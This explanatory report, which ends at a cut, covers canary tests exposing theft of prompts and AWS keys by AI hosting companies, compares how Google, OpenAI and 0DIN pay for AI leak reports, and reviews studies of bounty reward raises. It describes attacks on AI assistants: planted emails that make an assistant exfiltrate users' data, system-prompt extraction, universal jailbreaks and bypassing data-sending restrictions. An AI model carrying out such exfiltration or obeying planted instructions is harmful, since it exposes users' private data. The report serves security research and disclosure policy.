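Moore's team found signs that intruders had broken into at least three hosting companies. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and in the worst case attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some of the keys within hours of Moore sending the prompts. Across the experiment, they used stolen keys to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS, searched for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep their access. None of the three companies knew of the theft until Dragos told them. The attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which had passed through the same systems.

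The team could link a theft to a request and its route, but it often could not tell which company on the route was responsible. Of the about 2,000 routes it mapped, hundreds included a system it could not identify. To narrow the search, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used. He concluded that some resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who tried the credentials. Cybernews reports that the resellers could do this with standard logging tools, without exploiting any flaw. A provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore inferred that someone was copying data where requests entered the provider's systems.

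By contrast, computers at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models between July and October. They also opened about two-thirds of those in requests marked for no data collection or for zero data retention, a setting that is supposed to prevent storage. Some American hosts that offered the laboratory's models forwarded requests to it. According to Moore, a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives a request.

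An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than a login with a stolen key. Nobody has an innocent reason to log in with a stranger's AWS key, but an automated system may open every link it finds, so a visit proves only that the text containing the link arrived somewhere. Some visits are harder to explain as automatic. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several devices opened afterwards. Another link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

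Dragos published the results on 19 November. OpenRouter, a large router, dropped three hosting companies, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Neither firm named them. OpenRouter said the breach had not involved its own systems. It also stopped offering 125 connections as zero-retention until they pass a check, some only as a precaution. It began adopting its own canary tests, which would let it check a host's promises continually, whereas Moore's experiment lasted five months.

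About 200 stolen keys among nearly two million prompts is roughly one in 10,000. That is not the rate at which AI services leak, because it depends on which routes Moore chose, and a canary reveals a theft only when the thief uses it. Techno-Science notes that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. The experiment also does not show that providers whose canaries sent no signal are secure. Moore planted keys, logins and links, which thieves can try immediately and which send a signal when they do. The experiment would have missed an intruder who ignored these and copied only customers' source code or medical notes.

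## What counts as a payable leak at Google, OpenAI and 0DIN

A tester who proves that data leaked, with a canary or otherwise, is paid only if the buyer's rules cover that kind of leak. Suppose a planted email makes an AI assistant send out a user's private messages, and the attack works one time in five. Google might pay up to $15,000 for a report of this attack on one of its own main products. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that buys reports about other companies' models, might pay up to $2,500. OpenAI's rules would exclude the report because they require this kind of attack to work at least half the time.

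Google published its first criteria for AI bugs in October 2023, as an extension of an existing bounty (Google, 2023). In October 2025 it opened a separate AI programme with new reward amounts. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists them. OpenAI runs two bounties. Its security bounty covers ordinary software flaws, and OpenAI raised those rewards in November 2026. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers attacks on its AI agents and leaks of its proprietary information. 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) last updated its terms on 2 October 2026.

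| What leaks | Google | OpenAI | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training text | Only sensitive, non-public text (2023 criteria) | No set reward; may pay for academic papers | $5,000 |
| Hidden instructions | Only if they contain sensitive information (2023 criteria) | Not named | $100, but closed for every listed model |
| Hidden reasoning | Not named | Covered by the safety bounty | Not named |
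| A user's data, through planted text | Up to $15,000 | Up to $7,500, if the attack works at least half the time | Up to $2,500 under the terms |
| A user's data, through an ordinary software fault | Covered by other Google bounties | Up to $30,000 before bonuses, or $100,000 for exceptional finds | Not covered |
| Nothing: a jailbreak alone | No reward | No reward outside private campaigns | $500 to $1,000 |

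### Training text and hidden instructions

In 2023 Google agreed to pay for training data extraction only when the recovered text was sensitive and not already public. It directed complaints about copyrighted text to a separate feedback channel. Under these rules, a tester would have earned nothing for getting a model to recite a bestselling novel. The 27,171 passages that Nasr and colleagues counted in ChatGPT would not have qualified either, because the researchers confirmed each one by finding it in public data.

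This rule makes it hard for outsiders to prove a payable leak. Finding a passage on the web is good evidence that the model memorized it, but it also makes the passage ineligible for a reward. A passage that isn't on the web might be the private text Google wants reported, or the model might have made it up, and only Google can search its training data to check. Since October 2025 Google has also required reporters to verify their findings first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and an outsider usually can't do that for this kind of leak. Testers might recognize their own private details. They could also plant a canary in a document and wait for a later model to learn it, but they wouldn't know whether Google had trained on the document.

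It is unclear how far the 2025 programme covers such reports. SecurityWeek's list of qualifying attacks has no separate entry for training data, although a leak of someone's private details might count as exfiltration of sensitive data. The 2023 criteria were also confusing, because Google wrote that training data extraction was "also called membership inference", which is the easier task that Microsoft set its contestants. A tester who could show only that a record was in the training data would not have met Google's requirement to reconstruct the text.

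0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* page lists a $5,000 reward for extracting training data. But 0DIN has even less data than Google to check a report against, because it doesn't own the models and cannot search their training data. OpenAI's safety bounty has no category for training text, so the 2023 ChatGPT attack would still not clearly fit either of OpenAI's programmes.

Google would pay for a leaked system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a model, only if it contained sensitive information. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets a price of $100 for one but marks the category as not applicable for every model it lists. Its entry for Cohere's Command R links to the company's documentation on system prompts. The low price makes sense given that Serpa and colleagues extracted planted codes from most of the models they tried. A buyer has little reason to pay for something almost any competent tester can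 get. However, 0DIN's bounty page puts system-prompt extraction in its $2,500 class, so a tester who read only that page would expect 25 times as much.

Of the three, only OpenAI mentions hidden reasoning. Its safety bounty covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, as well as other flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. The clause was two months old when Green told OpenAI about the reasoning blocks that could be moved between accounts. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his result.

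0DIN offers $15,000 for model weights. Google pays up to $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Google's 2023 criteria required the exact weights or architecture of a confidential model, so a close approximation earned nothing.

### Users' data

Google's 2025 programme sorts products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the main office applications, such as Gmail. The standard tier includes AI Studio and Jules, two tools for developers, and the third tier covers the remaining AI features. Google pays up to $15,000 for exfiltration of sensitive data in the first two tiers and up to $10,000 in the third. It pays more for attacks that change a victim's account or data, up to $20,000 for a flagship product, and bonuses for exceptional reports can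 bring that to $30,000.

These amounts replaced a grid in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that combined impact with probability. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability covered what an attacker would need beforehand, such as a victim's ID, and how likely the victim was to notice. A report that scored high on both could earn up to $13,337. One with high impact and low probability earned $1,337, and one that scored low on both earned only public credit. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's managers admitted the scope for AI rewards "wasn't always clear". Under the new programme, a single panel judges each report as both a security flaw and a form of abuse, and pays whichever reward is higher.

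Google seems to have paid out little through its open AI programme before that change. It awarded just over $50,000 for AI reports in the first year. If it paid only for the one report in six that led a product team to act, the average payment was around $2,100. By October 2025 the total had passed $430,000, but Google had paid over $400,000 at the Tokyo event that April. If the $430,000 includes the event, almost all the money went to people Google had invited.

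How much OpenAI pays for a leak of user data depends heavily on how the data gets out. In October 2026 the security company Parameter found that opening a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose all of the victim's chats, including unshared ones. The flaw was in a third-party component for typing formulas, which accepted messages from other windows without properly checking their origin. An attacker could use it to run code in the victim's session and send the chats to another server. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI raised the flaw's severity rating three days later, blocked the attack by 26 October and paid $5,000, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026).

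A planted email that made ChatGPT send out the same chats would harm the victim just as much, but OpenAI would handle it under the safety bounty, which pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Until November 2026, that was slightly more than OpenAI's usual maximum of $6,500 for a software flaw. OpenAI then raised the usual maximum for a critical software flaw in its core products to $30,000, and press accounts of the increase mention only the security bounty. The gap may exist because engineers can find and repair a faulty check in a program, whereas a fix for one planted email may not stop the next one.

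The safety bounty also requires that the fault lie in the design or implementation of a current OpenAI product, and that clear steps exist to address it. Any victim account must be a test account that the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. This protects real users, and testers can easily comply for many attacks. They can put a canary in the inbox of their own second account, send that account a planted email and check whether the canary leaks. The rule works badly for faults that mix up data between customers at random, because a tester cannot trigger them on a chosen account. Uzonyi came across what looked like a stranger's medical data in ordinary use, and he could not have staged that with test accounts.

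Under its terms, 0DIN pays for an application flaw only if it starts with a prompt injection and leads to an unauthorized action. It rates reading data as low to medium severity, changing data as medium to high, and running commands as high to severe. Medium severity pays up to $2,500. The bounty page lists higher amounts, with $5,000 for sensitive text from a model's context and $15,000 for data that crosses from one customer to another. Two of these prices could apply to the same leak, so 0DIN lets a tester send a summary first. Within three business days, it says whether the flaw is in scope and what it will probably pay. A tester can therefore learn the likely price before writing the full report, though usually not before finding the flaw. Neither Google nor OpenAI promises such a reply in its published rules.

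### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

Google gave three reasons in 2024 for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who carries it out, so it's hard to say which user it harms. Google pays only the first person to report a trick, and two jailbreaks can use the same trick with different wording, which makes it hard to decide who reported it first. Finally, any model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so fixing the reported ones might never make a difference.

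The last two reasons apply almost as well to planted instructions. An attacker can reword a malicious email as easily as a jailbreak, and Google still pays for reports of emails that steal data. The first reason separates planted instructions from jailbreaks, because a planted email has a victim. The system's owner can also often limit the damage without teaching the model to recognize every wording, for example by restricting where the assistant may send data. Such restrictions can fail, as Babo's attack on ChatGPT showed, but a tester can then report a specific failure.

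Google's 2025 announcement excluded prompt injection and jailbreaks but offered $15,000 for exfiltration. Google appears to pay according to the damage, whatever the technique. Planted text that makes Gemini send out a private file is exfiltration, while text that makes it write something silly is a content problem, which Google wants users to report through the product's feedback button. Google says this route also captures the model version and the surrounding conversation, which its engineers need to investigate.

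OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty on similar grounds, adding that model safety problems often need substantial research. But it pays for some jailbreaks in private campaigns. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* announced a rise from $25,000 to $50,000 in the reward for a universal jailbreak on biological topics, open to accepted applicants. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards across many dangerous questions. The campaign covered both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until 27 July 2026, and only GPT-5.6 afterward. Limiting the prize to universal jailbreaks on biological topics addresses much of Google's objection. Duplicates are easier to spot when only broad methods count, and the people at risk are those a biological weapon could hurt, so it no longer matters that the attack stays within one session. Google instead said in 2024 that it would give grants to selected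 researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to measure their impact and recognize duplicates.

0DIN buys jailbreaks from anyone for $500 to $1,000 each because it can sell what it learns from them, but it refuses some that are too easy or too minor to interest its customers. For most Claude models, it doesn't pay for getting past refusals about illegal drugs, and for the Grok models it also excludes copyright violations.

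### The 50% rule

OpenAI does not explain the 50% threshold in its announcement of the safety bounty, but it requires planted text to hijack the agent "reliably" and says the programme's goal is "to reward for bug fixes". When an attack rarely works, engineers cannot easily tell whether a fix has stopped it or whether it has just failed by chance.

Google's published criteria include no such threshold, but its first-year review describes the trouble unreliable attacks cause. Reviewers sometimes could not reproduce an attack even when the report was well written and came with a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and further tuning can make a flaw disappear and then come back. When an attempt fails, reviewers cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works "about once every hundred times" and they should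 keep trying.

This table shows how quickly the reviewer's work grows. The middle column gives the number of tries a reviewer needs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. The last column gives the average number of leaks if an attacker sends the attack to 10,000 people, assuming each attempt has the same chance of success.

| How often the attack works | Tries needed to see it once | Leaks among 10,000 people |
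|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |

An attack that works 5% of the time falls far outside OpenAI's rule, yet it would leak the data of about 500 people out of 10,000. Criminals who send phishing emails accept low success rates because another email costs them almost nothing. They can also email the same person again. If the attempts are independent, 14 emails that each work 5% of the time have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. They may not be independent, since whatever stopped the first email may stop the others, and the victim may notice. OpenAI does not say whether a tester may count the 14 emails as one attack.

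For attacks near the threshold, it is hard to show that the true success rate exceeds one half. An attack that works 45% of the time could easily succeed 11 times in 20 by luck. The standard test is to calculate how often an attack that works exactly half the time would do at least as well by chance. At that rate, twenty tries have 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes, and 21,700 of them (2.1%) contain 15 or more successes, so 15 successes are strong evidence that the true rate is above one half. For 14 successes the figure is 5.8%, just over the 5% that researchers usually allow, so the tester needs at least 15.

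That test favours attacks that work nearly every time. An attack that works 90% of the time will almost always reach 15 out of 20. One that works every time could pass with five successes in a row, since an attack that works half the time has only a 3.1% chance of doing that. An attack that works 60% of the time meets OpenAI's rule but would reach 15 out of 20 only about one time in eight, and the tester would need around 150 tries to have a good chance of proving that it qualifies. OpenAI doesn't say how many tries it expects or how sure it wants to be, and a reviewer may accept an attack that works in most of a handful of tries. Heavy proof requirements can put testers off, so a looser check may be the better choice.

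A tester can also pass by luck if nobody counts the failures. If an attack works half the time, a tester could run ten batches of 20 attempts and submit only the best one. The chance that at least one batch has 15 or more successes is about 19%. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for a log of every attempt or by running their own.

The threshold measures how practical an attack is. It is a poor test of whether the weakness exists, because a model will not produce a random 16-character canary by accident. If the canary leaves the tester's account even once in 100 tries, the leak is real. A programme could accept that single success as proof and use the success rate to set the price. Google's old grid came close to this, since it paid less for less likely attacks but could still pay something, though its rules did not specify whether a model's own randomness counted towards probability.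 0DIN says it considers reproducibility when it sets severity, without a fixed cutoff.

The main reason for a high threshold is to save reviewers' time, but reviews may be getting faster. In a project called Defense Factory, OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. If software can run an attack 299 times overnight, a reviewer no longer has to guess whether a rare failure is real. An attack that works 1% of the time would still be harder to fix than one that works 50% of the time, but confirming it would take much less of the reviewer's time than it does now.

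### OpenAI's higher rewards in November 2026

OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced an earlier increase in its top reward, from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, in March 2025. One of OpenAI's limited-time promotions also doubled the usual rewards for access control flaws to between $400 and $13,000 until 30 April that year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

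On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for less exceptional flaws, more than quadrupling, on average, the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings. It also introduced three bonuses that multiply the base amount. A high-quality report earns 15% more, and a flaw in a recently launched feature earns 30% more, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. The third bonus rewards loyalty and has five tiers, the highest called 31337, hacker slang for "elite".

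OpenAI's own worked examples show how the bonuses combine. The largest is $171,925 for an exceptional flaw with a base of $100,000. The first two bonuses bring that to $149,500, so the top loyalty tier must add another 15%:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers apply to a second example, from Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. A flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would have earned $6,500 before the rise. It would now earn $51,577, a base of $30,000 multiplied by all three bonuses. Most of the increase comes from the base, which is 4.6 times as high, and the bonuses multiply it by a further 1.7. Few people would collect every bonus. A newcomer who sent an excellent report about an older feature would get $34,500, assuming the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing.

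OpenAI pays a quality bonus for evidence that saves its engineers time, meaning a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and proves its impact. The bonus is worth up to $4,500 on a critical flaw with a $30,000 base, before the other bonuses. The bonus for new features is twice as large, and OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for testing them. Newly launched features have had the least scrutiny, and an early report lets OpenAI fix a flaw before many people depend on the feature. However, testers have less reason to look again at old code, such as the shared links through which Parameter got in.

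OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet paid for. For bounties it had paid in the previous 30 days, it promised to pay any difference in the base and loyalty amounts. Parameter's $5,000 bounty fell within that period. The developer Simon Willison had said it might be too low for what the flaw could do. If OpenAI rated the flaw like the one-click takeover in its example, Parameter would receive several times the original sum. Back-payment also gives testers less reason to delay reporting a flaw when they expect a rise, but only if they trust the company to do it again.

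### How 0DIN turns reports into tests

Google and OpenAI buy reports mainly to fix their own products. 0DIN cannot fix anyone's model, so it makes money from the reports by selling tests based on them. According to 0DIN, its staff check each report, sort it by type of attack and turn suitable reports into probes. A probe is an automated test that sends a known attack to a model and scores the reply. 0DIN sells access to its probes, along with a scanner that runs them on a schedule and tools for detecting attacks. A company can scan its chatbot before launch, and again after each update to see whether an old weakness has returned.

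In March 2026, 0DIN released a free version of the scanner, which it built on Garak, an open tool from Nvidia. The release contained 179 community probes in 35 families and six from the bounty library of paid reports, according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. 0DIN kept most of the paid reports for its customers.

0DIN's business model affects how it treats testers. It pays only for flaws that affect the latest generation of a model, because customers have little use for attacks on retired ones. It also pays for duplicates. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split the reward, and the better report earns extra. For a low-severity flaw, the second reporter gets half the reward and the third gets a fifth, so three people who found the same $500 flaw would get $500, $250 and $100. Under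 Google's rule, the second and third would get nothing. Paying for duplicates costs 0DIN little and makes it less likely that a tester will spend days on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it first.

After agreeing a contract with the tester, 0DIN tries to contact the company that makes the model or application, which can ask for the full report. For flaws in applications, the company has up to 120 days to make repairs before 0DIN publishes. If three attempts at contact over two weeks fail, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. For flaws in models, it waits until it judges that the attack no longer matters for mainstream models. Paying customers may not have to wait, since in March 2026 0DIN offered a trial that included probes it had not yet made public. Early access helps a company protect a chatbot built on someone else's model, but it also gives more people working attacks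 while the flaw is unfixed.

A tester who sells to 0DIN also has less legal protection. Mozilla can't promise that OpenAI or Google won't take legal action against the tester. OpenAI's safe harbour covered people who followed its rules, which required them to discuss flaws only through its Bugcrowd programme and to keep the details confidential until OpenAI agreed to release them. Selling a ChatGPT flaw to 0DIN would apparently break both conditions.

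Once 0DIN has a probe, its customers have to deal with the randomness of models. A scan that runs an attack five times will almost certainly detect it if it works half the time, but about three scans in four will miss an attack that works 5% of the time and show the customer a clean result.

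## What Google got for raising its rewards in 2024

Google raised the rewards in its main bounty in July 2024, and its researchers later compared what outsiders had found before and after. The comparison gives companies that raise their rewards, as OpenAI did in November 2026, some idea of how many more flaws testers will find for the extra money. It is only a partial guide to finding leaks from AI models, because Google's raise covered ordinary software flaws.

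### A race for the same flaw

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, describe a bounty as a race between testers who want the reward and attackers who want to profit from a break-in. Both search the same software for the same severe flaw. The company pays only for the first valid report. In the model, an attacker who comes second also earns nothing, because the first attack alerts the company, which then closes the flaw.

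Each searcher's chance of winning depends on how many others are searching and how hard they work:

chance of being first = (1 ÷ number of searchers) × (1 + own effort − average effort of the others)

Effort is a number between 0 and 1. If five testers and five attackers all work equally hard, each has a 10% chance of finding the flaw first, so the testers have a combined chance of 50%. If each tester's effort is 0.2 higher than each attacker's, a tester's chance rises to 11.1% and an attacker's falls to 8.9%. This raises the testers' combined chance to about 56%.

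Testers work harder when the reward and the boost to their reputation are worth more, and attackers work harder when they expect more profit from a break-in. Both work less when searching costs more or when they have more rivals. A higher reward makes testers work harder but doesn't change how hard attackers work. The company is therefore paying for both the report and a lower chance that a criminal finds the flaw first.

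In the model, attackers oddly ignore how hard their rivals work. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) attributes this to the simple formula above. In the paper's other version of the model, where a searcher's chance depends on the ratio of their effort to their rivals', a higher reward still lowers the attackers' chances.

In the model, the best reward for a severe flaw rises by 50 cents for every dollar that a break-in would cost the company. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of reputation that a tester gains, so public credit can replace some of the cash. In a private bounty, inviting more experts lowers each one's chance of being paid, and each puts in less effort. Against ten attackers, the best number of invitations is about five under the model's formula.

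One of the model's assumptions fits data leaks poorly. A thief may copy data without alerting anyone, as in the thefts that Moore's planted keys exposed, so several thieves can use the same flaw. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions. The model also can't predict how many more reports a particular raise will bring, which depends on how real testers respond.

### What Google changed

Google had hardly changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. Its engineers said it raised them in 2024 because its systems had become more secure and flaws took much longer to find, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*. The new amounts applied from 11 July. The top reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. An exceptionally good report on one of the most sensitive products could raise that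 to $151,515.

Google also began to base its rewards for some leaks on the kind of data they exposed. A faulty permission check in its most sensitive applications had earned up to $13,337, whatever data got out. The new maximum was $50,000 if the flaw exposed especially sensitive personal information, $31,337 for other personal or confidential information, and still $13,337 for any other data. Faulty permission checks include flaws like the one Hodkasia found at Meta AI.

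In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to measure the effect of the raise. Most of the team worked at Google, including Krzysztof Kotowicz, one of the two engineers who had announced it. The records covered January 2023 to December 2024 and contained 957 distinct flaws reported by 487 people. They included flaws in Google's cloud services, which moved to a separate programme with similar rewards in October 2024. The team left out flaws found through grants and live events.

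For comparison, the team used 367 flaws that 199 people had reported to two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, one covering abuse of Google's products and the other open-source software. If reports had risen just as much there, something other than the raise would probably have caused the increase.

### More of the most valuable flaws

Testers found an average of 35.4 flaws a month before the raise and 48.3 afterwards, an increase of 37%. In the comparison programmes the monthly average rose from 14.9 to 16.5, which could easily be due to chance.

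A before-and-after average can mislead if the numbers were already climbing, so the team also used a regression discontinuity design. This fits one line to the monthly counts before the July 2024 change and another to the counts after it, then measures the gap between the lines at that point. Because a flaw can take months to find, the team also checked whether the count began to climb faster after July.

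The gap was about 13 flaws a month, but a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the raise had no effect. The overall increase also disappeared when the team excluded the cloud flaws, which made up about 40% of the total. Publicity for the new cloud programme may have produced some of the increase. A large grant in December 2024 may have drawn leading testers away from the rest of the main programme. The evidence that higher rewards brought in more flaws of every kind is therefore weak.

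The evidence is better for valuable flaws, which the team identified in three ways. Tier measures how important the affected system is, and Tier 0 covers systems where a flaw would have global impact. Severity measures how much damage the attack could do. Merit is a mark that Google's reviewers give to exceptional reports. A single flaw can count in all three categories.

The table also gives the elasticity, which is the percentage change in valid findings divided by the percentage change in reward. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the reward doubles the findings. The last column shows Google's extra spending on rewards divided by the number of extra flaws.

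| Flaws | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity | Cost of each extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | about 0.25 | $17,100 |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.24 | $17,600 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 5.7 | $5,064 → $11,567 | 2.16 | $13,900 |

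The number of Tier 0 flaws found increased most, from six in the 18 months before the raise to 20 in the six months after it. The jump in July was too large to attribute to chance. The size of the elasticity is much less certain because the starting count was so small, and the team's 95% range runs from 2.2 to 32.4.

The number of high-merit reports did not jump in July but climbed steadily afterwards, as one would expect if good reports take time to prepare. Their elasticity with respect to rewards could be as low as 0.7. Reports of high-severity flaws clearly rose on average, but the team could not show either a jump in July or a faster climb afterwards.

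Flaws in Tier 0 rose from about 1% of the total to about 7%, while the share from Tier 2, Google's ordinary applications, fell by half. Testers seem to have moved some of their effort to the more important systems.

The elasticities depend on the average reward Google paid, which can change even when the price list does not. In the comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% without a raise, presumably because testers found a different mix of flaws. The percentages in the table therefore reflect both the flaws testers found and the rewards Google offered.

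### What each extra flaw cost

The average reward for a high-severity flaw after the raise was $7,558, but each extra one cost Google more than twice that:

(15.33 × $7,558 − 9.88 × $2,292) ÷ (15.33 − 9.88) = about $17,100

Google had to pay the higher rate for every high-severity flaw, including the ten or so a month that testers were already reporting for $2,292 each. Of the $17,100 that Google spent per extra flaw, about $7,600 was the reward for that flaw. The other $9,500 was the increase in rewards for flaws that testers would have reported anyway.

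Google, however, had been receiving only one Tier 0 flaw every three months, so it had few existing finds to pay more for. About $16,600 of the $17,600 is the reward for the extra flaw, and about $1,000 is higher pay for existing finds. A raise therefore costs less per extra flaw when it applies to a kind that testers rarely report. Google similarly limited its own raise by leaving the rewards for its lowest-priority systems unchanged.

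The $17,100 estimate assumes that the raise caused the entire increase in high-severity flaws, which the team could not establish. If half the increase would have happened anyway, each extra flaw cost about $31,900. The estimate also leaves out the time Google's staff spent checking reports.

Paying for an extra flaw was worth much more if an attacker would otherwise have found it first than if Google's own engineers would have found it the following month. Wang and colleagues did not compare the outsiders' flaws with those Google finds internally, and they call this comparison a major open question.

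### Who found them

The team counted anyone who had reported to the programme before the raise as a veteran and everyone else as a newcomer. Google's data went back only to 2018, so a few newcomers may have been returning after a long break.

Newcomers account for much of the increase in the total. Veterans found fewer flaws after the raise than the programme had received before it, but the drop was no larger than the usual one as people leave or run out of ideas. Newcomers found a larger share of the flaws than in either the first half of 2024 or the second half of 2023, although the number of newcomers had not risen. Google had attracted a small group of very productive ones, while most people who tried the programme for the first time still found nothing.

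Veteran testers were a main source of the increase in high-value flaws found. The researchers suggest that some had always been able to find Tier 0 flaws, and that the higher rewards made the longer search worthwhile.

One explanation for why Google's higher rewards did not bring in more people is that most participants come across flaws while using Google's products for something else. These people need enough money to justify writing up a report, but beyond that a higher reward changes little. Professional testers depend on the income and can choose where to work, so they respond to pay.

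### Why testers on HackerOne seemed less responsive

Sridhar and Ng (2021) found in an earlier study, *Hacking for good*, that money mattered much less. They analysed more than 50,000 valid reports to companies that used HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020, and estimated the median elasticity of reports to rewards at 0.1 to 0.2. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and they estimated that doubling its average reward would bring in about half a report more a month. They concluded that testers were mostly motivated by experience, reputation or a wish to do some good.

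Google's elasticity for flaws of all kinds was 0.21, close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate. Sridhar and Ng could not separate the most valuable flaws from the rest because they had no reliable measure of severity, which probably made their estimate too low. Severe flaws earn higher rewards but are harder to find, so a programme that receives many of them will have a high average reward and fewer reports, and without data on severity, higher pay will seem to have had little effect.

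The HackerOne study also contains an early hint of what happened at Google. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care little about the size of the reward because they want exposure, while the best testers have other offers and do respond to it. An average across all testers on the platform would hide that difference.

Some of Google's gain may also have come from other companies' bounty programs, since the newcomers who did so well may have switched from them. To the researchers' knowledge, no major competitor changed its rewards during the study period, so Google's pay rose relative to theirs. If several large companies raised their rewards together, each would probably gain less.

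It is unclear how strongly bounty programmes compete for the same people. An earlier version of the HackerOne study, *Hacking for Good*, found that new programmes reduced the number of reports to existing ones, but the published version found no statistically significant effect.

In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne summarizes work with researchers from MIT and Harvard on the market for undisclosed flaws. It argues that price alone does not control that market. According to that work, defenders get more for their money by paying for tools and techniques that help people find flaws. HackerOne earns its money from bounties, so it had no obvious reason to play down the effect of higher rewards.

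### How far the raise explains the gain

Wang and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as a firm measure of cause and effect. Testers may have heard about the raise weeks or months after July, which would make any jump harder to detect. The number of flaws also changes as Google's engineers write new code. The team knew of no major change to the software in 2024 but could not measure how many flaws it contained. They also could not check every rival buyer, including exploit brokers, who buy a narrow range of flaws for far more than bounties pay.

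The study ended in December 2024 because 2025 was harder to interpret. That year, AI tools for finding flaws and writing reports spread, and OpenAI, Apple and others raised their rewards. The number of flaws in Google's main programme kept growing until at least September 2025, but Tier 0 flaws and high-merit reports tapered off late in that period. Testers may already have found the easier ones. If so, part of the gain in late 2024 came from a limited supply of flaws, and a buyer shouldn't expect the same monthly increase to last.

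Google's total spending on bounties continued to rise. Google (2025) reported paying just under $12 million to over 600 people in 2024, and it paid more than $17 million in 2025.

### AI reports were in the comparison group

Until Google opened a separate AI programme in October 2025, it handled AI reports through its abuse programme. Wang and colleagues used the abuse programme, whose rewards did not rise, as one of their two comparisons. Their study therefore does not test how higher rewards would affect reports of leaks from AI models.

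Google paid only $55,000 for AI bug reports in 2024, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. That would have covered about three more reports of high-severity flaws in its main programme, at $17,100 each.

The results should apply best to leaks through the ordinary software around a model. The missing check at Meta AI and the flaw in ChatGPT's shared links were the kinds of fault that Google's main programme has long covered, and professional testers already know how to look for such faults.

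In the race model, the first report leads to a fix, so the model is harder to apply to memorized text. A higher reward might have led someone to report the repetition attack to OpenAI sooner, but the training text would still have been in the model.

Google's higher rewards worked best for flaws that testers had rarely reported. If working attacks that plant instructions for an AI assistant are plentiful, more money may mainly bring in new wordings of the same trick. But few professionals may have looked closely at these systems, in which case higher pay could attract them, as it did at Google.

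Google's Tokyo event in April 2025 drew about half as many AI reports as Google had received in all of 2024. Google had changed the participants and the time limit as well as the rewards, so nobody can tell which of these changes mattered. Google paid an average of about $5,700 a report in Tokyo, compared with about $12,300 at an event for its cloud services two months later.

Google has since adjusted other rewards according to how hard the flaws are to find. In May 2026 it cut some Chrome browser rewards and dropped bonuses for finds that it said AI had made "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). At the same time it raised the top reward for attacks on its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. In October it raised some Chrome rewards again, quadrupling the base payment for memory-corruption flaws to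 $2,000, according to Gangwar's *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026).

Anyone repeating the 2024 study on AI leaks would need new programmes to compare against. The abuse programme no longer handles AI reports. The open-source programme temporarily stopped accepting reports about Google's products in October 2026 after a surge of automated submissions, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

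## Testing by agreement and testing without it

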